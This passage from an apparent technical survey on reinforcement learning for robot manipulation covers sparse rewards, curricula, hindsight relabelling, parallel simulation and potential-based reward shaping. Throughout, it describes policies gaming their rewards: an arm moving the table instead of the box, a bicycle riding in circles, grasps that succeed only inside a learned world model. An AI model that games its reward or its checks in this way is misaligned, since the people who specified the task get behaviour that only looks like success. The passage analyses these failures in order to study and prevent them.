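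Whether this is a simulator error depends on how a real gripper would respond to the same impact, since it might open, stay shut or break. No fix is needed if the aim was to find surprising ways of moving a box. If the aim was to study an arm with a seized gripper, making the simulated fingers rigid would solve the problem. If the worry is damage, a force limit like the ones in ManiSkill-HAB is the better fix.

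Designers sometimes put false physics in a simulator on purpose. ManiSkill-HAB rebuilds an older benchmark that used what its users call magical grasping, in which the nearest object within 15 cm jumps into the gripper. The fridge and drawers in the older benchmark had no solid handles, because no robot had to hold one. A policy that relies on magical grasping is not exploiting anything, but what it learns is just as useless on a real robot. Shukla and colleagues added the handles and required a real grip. Their policy for closing the fridge then succeeded in 86.8% of episodes in the training apartments but in none in the new ones, where the open door stood against a wall and the arm could not reach the handle. They note that magical grasping avoids this problem, so a benchmark that uses it would not reveal the failure.

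### Exploiting a learned simulator

Some researchers now train robot policies in a world model instead of a hand-written simulator. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will see after each action. The policy acts, the world model predicts the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next action. A second network, the reward model, judges from the predicted video whether the task succeeded. Researchers call these episodes imagined. The policy is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

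The characteristic exploit is a grasp that succeeds in the world model's prediction but fails in reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows an example. A policy trained on such an episode gets reward for the model's mistake. These errors grow over a long episode because the model builds each prediction on its earlier ones. They also grow over training because the policy starts to make movements that are not in the recordings. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds that the models are particularly unreliable on near misses, where a small error in the action decides the outcome.

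*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this failure a formal definition modelled on the one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking. The reward stays the same, and the two sides of the comparison are now the real dynamics $T$ and the learned dynamics $\hat{T}$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\hat{T}}(\pi) < J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi').$$

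Suppose a careful grip succeeds 70% of the time both in reality and in the model, while pinching the object by its edge succeeds 20% of the time in reality but 90% in the model. Training in the model then favours the edge pinch.

The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, with the same two exceptions as for reward hacking. For finite sets, the guarantee that unhackable rewards exist turns out to need an extra condition, which rules out a degenerate case. World models have no such guarantee, even under that condition. The paper also shows that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking by keeping the real dynamics and constructing a faulty reward under which the worse policy scores higher. Whether a failure counts as a bad simulator or a bad reward therefore depends partly on how one describes it.

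Theory does offer a safe horizon, a planning length within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur. Practical fixes also limit how far ahead the model predicts. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes keeping imagined episodes short and the policy close to its pretrained behaviour. Jiang and colleagues start some imagined episodes partway through the task, near the states where the current policy fails, so that the model has less to predict before the decisive contact. They also collect new episodes with the partly trained policy and update the world model on them.

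They tested this in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks with written instructions, and on two real arms. The LIBERO policies started from a single demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 episodes from LIBERO's own simulator for each suite of ten tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains in a world model. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Further training | LIBERO, all suites | LIBERO-Long | Real Franka arm | Real Piper arm |
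|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 13.8 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its less reliable world model. That fits the theory, but too little reward could also explain it, because a policy that seldom succeeds has little to learn from, with or without a world model. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO's simulator, with the same number of episodes and no world model to exploit, reached only 14.6% success on those tasks. The success rates alone don't show whether exploitation or lack of reward was responsible. Long tasks remain the weak point, and both *WoVR+* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) identify the build-up of prediction errors over long episodes as a central difficulty.

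The clearest measurement of the gap between prediction and reality comes from walking rather than manipulation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a published world model for a four-legged robot and trained policies in it. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but in a conventional physics simulator the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls, so the model could not learn what one looks like. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy.

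The lesson applies fairly directly to manipulation, because a model trained only on clean grasps has the same gap. But a more cautious model is not necessarily better. A version with five prediction heads erred in the other direction, predicting a fall in every episode by about step 17. Of the two policies trained inside this version, one stood still and the other fell every time.

The reward model adds errors of its own. *GroundedDream* (2026) checked its success classifier on videos from a conventional simulator and estimated a success rate of 58.4%, against a true rate of 55.2%. The gap is small partly because two kinds of error offset each other. The classifier missed 8 of 276 successes, and the percentages imply that it also passed 24 of 224 failures, a false acceptance rate of about 11%. These errors do not distort the final results, which use the simulator's own success signal. Any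 policy trained this way should be evaluated with the same precaution.

A test of the world model itself is harder to design. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that realistic video is not enough, because a convincing simulator may still rank policies wrongly. One test it describes compares how several versions of a policy rank in the model with how they rank on the real robot. Another counts impossible events, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. The survey also recommends testing the model under optimisation. This seems the most important test, because a model can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail once a policy has trained against it.

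### How common exploits are, and when they are faults

The moved table and the forced gripper are anecdotes that reached most readers through the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, which held about 60 cases by 2020, drawn from every kind of AI system. The post that introduced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, invites submissions that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". That rule is sensible for a teaching collection, but the list can't be used to estimate frequency because nobody submits the runs in which the arm pushed the box as intended. Plappert and colleagues trained four combinations of algorithm and reward on FetchPush, five times each, and described pushing and rolling. How often the arm moved the table in other people's runs is unknown. The list shows that such exploits occur and that competent designers miss them. Rates have to come from studies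 that count outcomes over all episodes, like ManiSkill-HAB, and these measure particular policies in particular tasks.

Counting examples also requires deciding which ones qualify, and Krakovna and colleagues concede in the list's introduction that the category is somewhat vague. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and helped win the game, at the other. They say there is no objective way to draw a line between the two.

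In robotics we can improve on that a little by asking whether the person who wanted the job done would accept the result, and whether the behaviour would still work outside the simulator. Rolling the box passes both tests. Pushing an object that human demonstrators had picked up, a shortcut that some pretrained policies discover during reinforcement learning, often passes both too. Moving the table might be acceptable if the box only had to end up under a camera, but not if other things were standing on the table, and it would not work if the table were bolted to the floor. A grasp that exists only in a world model's prediction fails however the task is interpreted, because the object never leaves the table.

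Dropping is hard to judge because whether it is acceptable depends on the object, which the success check doesn't take into account. A tin of soup will probably survive a drop, but a bowl might break. In the groceries task, the policy trained specially for the bowl set it down inside the goal region in 13.9% of episodes and dropped it in from outside in 22.8%, and the check counted both as successes.

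## Why a reward for final success seldom teaches a long task

An agent can exploit a reward only if it sometimes receives it. On a task with many stages, a sparse reward may never arrive, leaving the policy as random after days of training as it was at the start. Even if a few episodes pass the success check, the algorithm has to determine which of several hundred actions mattered. And a policy that has learned every stage still has to get all of them right in the same episode. Researchers call these obstacles exploration, credit assignment and compounding, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place.

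### Finding the first success

Suppose a task has $K$ stages and random behaviour completes each of them with chance $q$. A whole episode then succeeds with chance

$$P = q^K,$$

and the agent needs $1/q^K$ episodes on average to see its first reward. If it could practise one stage at a time, starting each where the previous one ends, it would need $1/q$ episodes per stage, or $K/q$ in all. With $q = 0.1$:

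| Stages | Chance that a random episode succeeds | Episodes until the first full success | Episodes if the agent practises one stage at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 60 |

At two seconds per episode, a million episodes take 23 days of simulated time. Going from three stages to six doubles the time needed for staged practice and multiplies the wait for a full success by a thousand.

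The formula assumes that the stages are independent, so the arm completes each with chance $q$ however it completed the others. In practice, a crooked grasp makes placing harder, and a slow first stage leaves less time for the rest. The exact figure is the product of each stage's chance given what came before, and it still shrinks with nearly every stage added. The last column is also too low, because it counts only the first success at each stage and ignores the practice that makes a stage reliable. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap between 60 and a million. The Lego arm fits the pattern, since it learned from sparse rewards to grasp a brick and to stack one already in its hand, but learned nothing from a sparse reward for the two together.

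A toy problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows the difficulty. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits, flips one per step, and gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved this for up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 patterns, whereas 40 bits allow about a trillion. A common remedy for poor exploration is a bonus for visiting new states, but Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that it would not help here, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

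### Tracing a late reward back to early actions

Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. They usually train it by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards a target built from the next one:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

With a sparse reward of 1 for success, $r_t$ is 0 at every step before the task succeeds. The algorithm can therefore evaluate an early action only through a long chain of estimates, each based on the estimate for the next step.

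The chain is slow because most of these algorithms, to keep training stable, compute the right-hand side with a target network, a copy of the value network that lags behind the original. Plappert and colleagues note that each update of this copy carries information about returns back only one step. A success at step 500 therefore takes about 500 updates to affect the estimated value of the first action. They found that the speed of early learning was often proportional to how frequently they updated the copy, but updating it too often made training unstable.

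The chain also collects errors. As an illustration, let every link add the same small error $\varepsilon$. After $H$ links the total is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 500$, this comes to about $99\varepsilon$, while a reward of 1 at that distance is discounted to $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. An error of 0.0001 per step would outweigh it. Errors of mixed sign would partly cancel, so experiments are needed to show whether they build up in practice.

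*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a setting where exploration could not be the problem. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and the data covered every state and action. The task was a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start.

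The experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate. On the longest lock, this cuts the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. Ordinary DQN's success fell faster as the lock grew. The two versions matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little.

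Park and colleagues then moved to four simulated robotics tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each, about a thousand times the usual amount. All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest manipulation task, in which an arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In a separate test of one of these methods, a network 35 times larger was not enough either.

Errors in value estimates can't fully explain the results on the cubes, because one of the four methods only imitates the recorded actions and estimates no values. According to Park and colleagues, the policy has a separate difficulty, because the right action now may depend in a complicated way on a goal hundreds of steps away. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that moves towards it helped on the cubes. Summing more real rewards before using an estimate helped on many of the other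 tasks. Their own method, SHARSA, combines both changes and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them all. A robot that learns by trial and error must also gather its own data, so it faces these difficulties in addition to the problem of exploration.

### Small failure rates multiply

If a task has ten independent stages and a policy completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task in about 60% of episodes ($0.95^{10}$). To finish 90% of the time, it would need to complete each stage nearly 99% of the time. This is true whatever reward the policy was trained with.

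Later stages can do worse than the product of the stages' success rates suggests, because they start from whatever state the earlier ones leave behind. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) trained simulated humanoids on 350 tasks that involve carrying objects. A policy trained on a curriculum, a planned order of practice, delivered the first object in 88.3% of attempts. If the second delivery had been equally hard and independent of the first, the policy would have completed 78% of tasks. It completed 47.2%, so it delivered the second object in about 53% of the attempts where it had delivered the first. The paper attributes this to a bias towards the rewards that are easiest to earn, which left the policy with too little skill at moving from one object to the next. Without a curriculum, the success rate was 2.3% on the first object and 0.0% on the whole task.

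Compounding also wastes practice. If every episode starts at the beginning, a policy with 95% success per stage reaches the tenth stage in only 63% of episodes, and spends most of each episode on things it can already do. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (Wong, 2026) moved the starting position to wherever the agent was currently struggling and left the reward unchanged. Success rose from 36.3% to 99.0% on a lifting task and from 91.0% to 93.2% on an assembly task.

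### A robot hand with and without demonstrations

In 2017, most successes of deep reinforcement learning in manipulation involved simple grippers. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. The hand had to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch and open a door, and hammer a nail into a board.

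They trained the hand from scratch with two algorithms, DDPG and natural policy gradient (NPG), and with both a sparse and a shaped reward. Under the sparse reward, random movement never succeeded at any task except the pen, so there was nothing to learn from on the ball, door and hammer tasks. Under the shaped reward, NPG learned all four tasks, while DDPG failed despite considerable tuning. Most of the tasks therefore needed a reward that guides the hand, but the choice of algorithm mattered just as much.

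The researchers then recorded 25 demonstrations per task and returned to the sparse reward. For every task except the pen, a person wearing a sensor glove gave the demonstrations in virtual reality. The lack of touch made this too difficult for the pen task, so the researchers used demonstrations from a policy they had already trained for a long time on a shaped reward.

Their method, DAPG, first trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions. Copying alone usually failed: the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. DAPG therefore keeps using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. At iteration $k$ it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in a direction based on

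$$\sum_{\text{own attempts}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s)\,w_k, \qquad w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times A_{\max}.$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in the policy's own attempts. The left-hand sum makes actions that worked more likely. The right-hand sum pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions, and its weight fades as the policy improves. The recorded swings become useful once the hand can pick up the hammer.

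These are the hours of simulated robot time that NPG, with or without DAPG's additions, needed to reach 90% success:

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Sparse reward and 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the ball | Never | 98 | 5.8 |
| Hammer the nail | Never | 50 | 6.1 |
| Open the door | Never | 16 | 4.7 |
| Turn the pen | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

Each iteration uses 200 attempts of two seconds. For the ball, the shaped reward took 880 iterations (176,000 attempts), and the demonstrations cut this to 52 (10,400 attempts). The paper's text gives the speed-up for this task as almost 30 times, but the figures in its table give 17. The speed-up of nearly 30 is for the pen, and it excludes the long training of the policy that supplied the demonstrations.

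The attempts last only two seconds, so the complete failures under the sparse reward are little evidence about credit assignment. They happen because exploration doesn't find a success, and demonstrations fix this by bringing the hand within reach of one.

To test robustness, Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the mass and size of the ball after training. The policy trained with the shaped reward had adapted to its particular ball and performed badly with others, while the one trained with demonstrations performed much better. When they trained on a mixture of sizes and masses, the hand failed to learn in a comparable time with the shaped reward, but with demonstrations it learned and became even more robust. They show these comparisons in plots, without quoting success rates in the text. They credit the human demonstrator's good habits, which may well be right, but the two policies also differ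 in their reward. The shaped reward led to odd finger positions and awkward grips on the hammer, so it may itself have caused some of the fragility.

### Results on household and assembly benchmarks

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) defines 1,000 everyday activities in realistic simulated homes. Its baselines tried three of them with a sparse reward: storing objects in a drawer, collecting rubbish, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. One agent sent commands to the robot's joints. Others chose from a menu of ready-made actions such as pick, place, navigate and wipe, which a motion planner carried out. These are success rates in percent:

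| What the policy controls | Storing | Collecting | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ready-made actions | 48 | 42 | 77 |
| Ready-made actions, with a short memory | 55 | 63 | 88 |
| Ready-made actions, tested with realistic grasping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top row is pure reinforcement learning. With the menu, the wiping task takes at least 6 choices and the rubbish task at least 16, so exploration becomes manageable. However, the setup leaves out most of the robotics. An object stuck to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it, and the same kind of policy never succeeded when tested without this help.

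The paper suggests that the zeros in the top row may come from difficulty with exploration or credit assignment, or from training signals that fade as they pass back through the network. It does not test these separately, so the zeros do not show which was responsible.

The earlier *BEHAVIOR* (2021) trained its agents until they stopped improving. It rewarded them for each part of the goal they achieved, which made reward easier to find than if only final success had counted. The agents still did not achieve a single part on the 12 simplest of its 100 activities. *BEHAVIOR* then started episodes partway through a successful human demonstration. Every agent failed when started ten seconds, or 300 control steps, before the end. Agents did worse the further from the end they started, which supports the argument about long horizons. But most failed even from one second before the end, a short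 horizon of 30 steps. Controlling a many-jointed body from camera images was evidently too hard for these algorithms at any horizon length.

Two other baselines with sparse rewards also seldom succeeded. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a lightweight version of the household activities, the agent occasionally completed the simplest of three tasks within a million steps, but never the other two. The baseline in RoboStep, a study of rewards for separate stages, averaged 8.8% success over 75 tasks.

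*FurnitureBench* (2023) is often cited in the same arguments, but its baselines are not pure reinforcement learning. In the benchmark, a real or simulated arm must assemble furniture in up to 3,000 steps. Its designers judged that learning from scratch might take millions of real interactions, so they supplied 219.6 hours of demonstrations and tested two methods that learn from them. Neither method joined any two parts in the full assembly tasks.

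Separate tests of each skill show that the robot was worst at inserting the table leg. For one table, with the parts near fixed positions, the better method succeeded in 80% of attempts at grasping the tabletop, 100% at placing it, 60% at picking up a leg, 10% at inserting it and 90% at screwing it in. Multiplied together, these rates give about 4%. On an easier task with one leg and 1,000 demonstrations, the arm always picked up the leg but failed to insert it 60% of the time. A model of ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time therefore describes this robot poorly, because it mainly needed to get better at insertion.

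Later work has surpassed these results in simulation. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) reached 98% success on the one-leg task with 50 demonstrations and a reward only for a completed joint. Imitation alone reached 54%. When the parts started further from their usual places, the figures fell to 76% and 26%. Reinforcement learning only corrected the movements of a policy that could already do the task about half the time, so the exploration problem did not arise. In 2026 another group trained a policy to do the same task without demonstrations by changing where training episodes start.

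### Treating failures as successes at another goal

Hindsight experience replay is the best-known case of a sparse reward working without demonstrations. It applies when the policy's input includes a goal, such as a target position for a box. If the arm tries to push the box to goal $g$ but the box ends up at $g'$, the policy can still learn from the attempt how to reach $g'$, though not how to reach $g$.

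For each step of the episode, the algorithm stores the usual record

$$(s_t,\; g,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t+1})$$

and a second one in which $g'$ replaces $g$. It also recalculates the reward, which is 0 if the box is at $g'$ after the step and −1 otherwise. This is legitimate because the goal influences which action the policy chooses but has no effect on how the box moves. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

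Relabelling raised the limit in the bit-flipping problem from 13 bits to at least 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested it on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. With the sparse reward alone, DDPG solved none of these tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress on sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. The arm also learned better with relabelling than with plain DDPG when trained on a single goal, though it learned faster with several.

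They repeated the tests with shaped rewards of the form

$$r = \lambda\,|g - b|^p - |g - b'|^p,$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the positions of the object before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$ this pays for being close to the goal, and with $\lambda = 1$ it pays for getting closer. None of the versions they tried taught the arm any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The sum of distances over an episode is a different quantity from whether the object ends up within the tolerance. And a clumsy arm that touches the box usually pushes it the wrong way, loses reward, and learns to leave the box alone, which they saw in some runs.

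In Plappert and colleagues' later experiments, relabelling did work with dense rewards, though less well than with sparse ones. Besides the bias towards one strategy, they point out that the value function has to reproduce a complicated formula of distances and angles under a dense reward, but only has to separate success from failure under a sparse one. The comparison supports sparse rewards when relabelling is available. It does not show that shaping is bad in general, and Popov and colleagues had taught an arm to stack bricks with more elaborate shaping.

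Relabelling helps with exploration only as far as random behaviour produces varied outcomes. If the gripper never touches the box, the relabelled goal is the place where the box already was, and the robot learns nothing about how to move it. This is why Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train the arm to pick up the box without starting half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that it was enough to put some of the goals on the table, where the arm could reach them by pushing the box. In furniture assembly, a thousand failed attempts would leave a loose leg in many different positions, but probably never in its hole.

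The method eases credit assignment a little but does not address compounding. It worked best when the substitute goal was a state the agent reached later in the same episode, often only a short distance ahead.

### Learning simpler tasks on the side

*Learning by Playing* (2018), by Riedmiller and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced Scheduled Auxiliary Control, or SAC-X. This method gives the agent several sparse rewards besides the one for the real task, such as rewards for touching an object, moving it, or bringing it above another one. The agent learns a separate policy for each reward. During an episode, a scheduler switches between policies, and every policy learns from all the data, whichever policy collected it. With this method, a simulated arm learned to stack blocks from scratch.

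In the earlier arithmetic, SAC-X replaces $q^K$ with something closer to $K/q$. Once the arm can lift a block, the scheduler can run the lifting policy and then switch to the stacking policy, which has only the last stage left to learn. The switch also shortens the sequence of actions that must be credited for a success.

SAC-X also avoids the failure in which an arm keeps holding its brick because holding is rewarded. The stacking policy receives reward only for stacking, so stopping at a grasp brings no reward. However, someone has to choose and write the auxiliary rewards. If none of them leads towards the missing stage, the agent can again find that stage only by chance. A badly measured auxiliary reward will teach its own policy the wrong skill, although the mistake does not become part of the reward for the real task. The chances of failure at each stage still compound, since the final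 policy has to perform all the stages in a row.

### Running a thousand simulations at once

When a robot explores by chance, running $N$ copies of a scene in parallel cuts the wait for a first success by a factor of $N$. With $q = 0.1$, a thousand copies therefore allow three more stages in the same time. The first success on the six-stage task comes after about half an hour of simulated time instead of 23 days, but on a nine-stage task it takes 23 days.

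In practice the gain from more copies can be smaller. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, observe that ordinary exploration stops benefiting from more copies because they all keep sampling the same narrow range of situations. Their method, OmniReset, varies the starting states. An episode may start with the object on the table and the gripper anywhere, the gripper at the object, the object already gripped in mid-air, or the object partly in place at its goal. The designer supplies the object, the goal and the workspace, and software generates the starting states without demonstrations.

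In simulation, the trained policies screwed in a table leg 93.9% of the time and inserted a drawer 89.6% of the time, in tasks based on the ones where the FurnitureBench baselines had failed. The policies learned the tasks backwards without being instructed to, succeeding first from states near the goal and then from states further away. On the leg task, Yin and colleagues also varied the number of copies of the simulation. With few copies, the policy improved from starts near the goal but not from the ordinary start. It learned the full task only with many copies. They suggest that large batches of data stop the policy from forgetting what it has learned while many of its harder episodes are still failing.

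This is the strongest evidence that long assembly tasks do not need demonstrations, but it does not show that a sparse reward is enough, because OmniReset also rewards moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the goal, with the same weights for every task. These extra terms are not enough by themselves either. A competing method with the same general reward, 100 demonstrations, and a bonus for following them made little progress when the objects' starting positions varied widely.

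The result is therefore mainly due to the combination of the starting states and the number of copies. Together they help with exploration, and starting near the goal also reduces the number of steps between an action and its reward. Failures still compound over a long task. Yin and colleagues assembled a table by training one policy per leg and switching between the policies with a script. If each leg had a 94% chance of success, independent of the others, all four would succeed about 78% of the time.

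In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) used a strictly sparse reward and one demonstration per task. Training starts near the end of the demonstration and works backwards, then moves on to new starting positions. Average success came close to 100% within an hour on 14 ManiSkill tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a peg. The method still worked when they removed the demonstrated actions and kept only the states, so the demonstration served mainly to provide useful starting points.

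Adding copies shortened training time up to about 1,024. Beyond that, training took longer because the simulator slowed down and the extra variety no longer made up for it. The benefit depended on how hard exploration was. For picking up a cube or pushing a block, 16 copies learned from fewer samples than 1,024 did. For stacking and peg insertion, 1,024 copies helped the policy extend from the demonstrated start to new ones, and could reduce the number of samples it needed.

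Even with parallel simulation, training failed completely when Choi and colleagues switched to PPO, the algorithm that OmniReset uses. The two studies use different rewards and starting states, so comparing them does not isolate the cause of the failure. Both methods also need a simulator that can start an episode from any chosen state.

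## Repairing hand-written rewards

Most methods that solve long tasks in simulation, including OmniReset, still use extra reward terms to guide the arm. Anyone who adds such terms has to check that no unwanted behaviour earns more reward than completing the task. One way of adding them has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged. The other common designs each block a particular exploit, and several introduce a new one.

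### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A lap with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres away again, so every lap earned a net reward.

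Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so moving back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that does this for long enough collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step in the wrong direction fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the bonus.

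### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, as a rough score of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

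which is the discount factor times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential.

To see what this does to the return, take an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted shaping terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

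Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The policy has no influence on where an episode starts, so every policy $\pi$ loses the same amount on average:

$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

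Subtracting the same number from every policy's return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal under the shaped reward is equally so under the original. No policy can hack the shaped reward at the expense of the original under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which requires the two rewards to rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the rule is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any added reward that breaks the rule can make a worse policy optimal, except one that only rescales the original reward. Designers often do know more, which is why less principled rewards can work.

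The table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus for approaching that has no penalty for withdrawing, as in the bicycle example, when an arm approaches a cube and withdraws again. The potential $\Phi$ is the reaching term from PickCube's dense reward, which is 0.24 when the gripper is 20 cm from the cube and 0.90 when it is 2 cm away. We set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and assume for simplicity that the arm covers the distance in one step. (With more steps, the potentials in between would cancel.)

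| Movement | Bonus for approaching only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 cm to 2 cm | 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 | 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.651 |
| From 2 cm back to 20 cm | 0 | 0.99 × 0.24 − 0.90 = −0.662 |
| Round trip, second step discounted | 0.66 | −0.005 |

In a 50-step episode, an arm could make 25 round trips and collect 16.5 from the approach bonus before discounting. Under potential-based shaping, a round trip instead reduces the reward, by slightly more than waiting at a distance for one step does. Hovering beside the cube reduces it by 0.009 per step, and the arm loses the remaining 0.90 when the episode ends. Whatever the arm does, the discounted shaping terms in an episode that starts 20 cm from the cube add up to −0.24.

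The discount factor in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the arm receives the plain change in potential, which leaves the small incentive to linger in advanced states that *Robo-Dopamine* warns about. *Robo-Dopamine* derives its own shaping term from a progress score that loses value over time, and adds this term to a reward of 1 for completing the task. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) applies the rule to a robot that has to push an object to a position where a gripper can grasp it. The potential rises as the object gets closer to such a position, so the robot earns reward for progress without having to attempt any grasps during training.

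### Where the guarantee stops

The proof needs a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which breaking this condition makes the agent prefer the wrong ending. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to one of two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward is $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors used in practice are nearly always much higher.

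A time limit counts as an ending too. If the designer of a 50-step task forgets this, an arm that happens to be 2 cm from the cube when time runs out keeps $0.99^{50} \times 0.90$, or about 0.54, as a reward for stopping there. Grześ had earlier suggested removing the shaping term from the last step only, but this moves the problem to the states just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero solves it, and the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. In practice, however, the arm then loses a large amount of reward on the last step, and it cannot tell when the loss is coming if its observations do not include the time left.

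Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a wrong goal, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. The arm that moved the table instead of the box would do just as well with shaping added. Shaping could have helped with the flipped brick, because the faulty term was only meant as guidance. If that term had been part of the potential, the arm would have received 0.25 for raising the brick's underside and lost it again by the end of the episode. The term could still have misled early exploration, but it could not have made flipping the brick the best policy.

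The same change would help the arm that held its brick instead of stacking it. With the lifting reward expressed as a potential, the arm no longer accumulates reward by holding the brick, and what it gained by lifting is later subtracted whether or not it tries to stack. If a failed attempt carries no penalty of its own, any chance of success then makes trying to stack the better choice.

### A perfect potential that fails to teach

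The guarantee applies to the policy that a convergent algorithm would find with unlimited training, not to what an agent has learned after a few million steps. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has exactly the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates and then training on the original reward. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections to their estimates and choose their next action with the same probabilities. Shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can misdirect the agent until enough experience corrects it.

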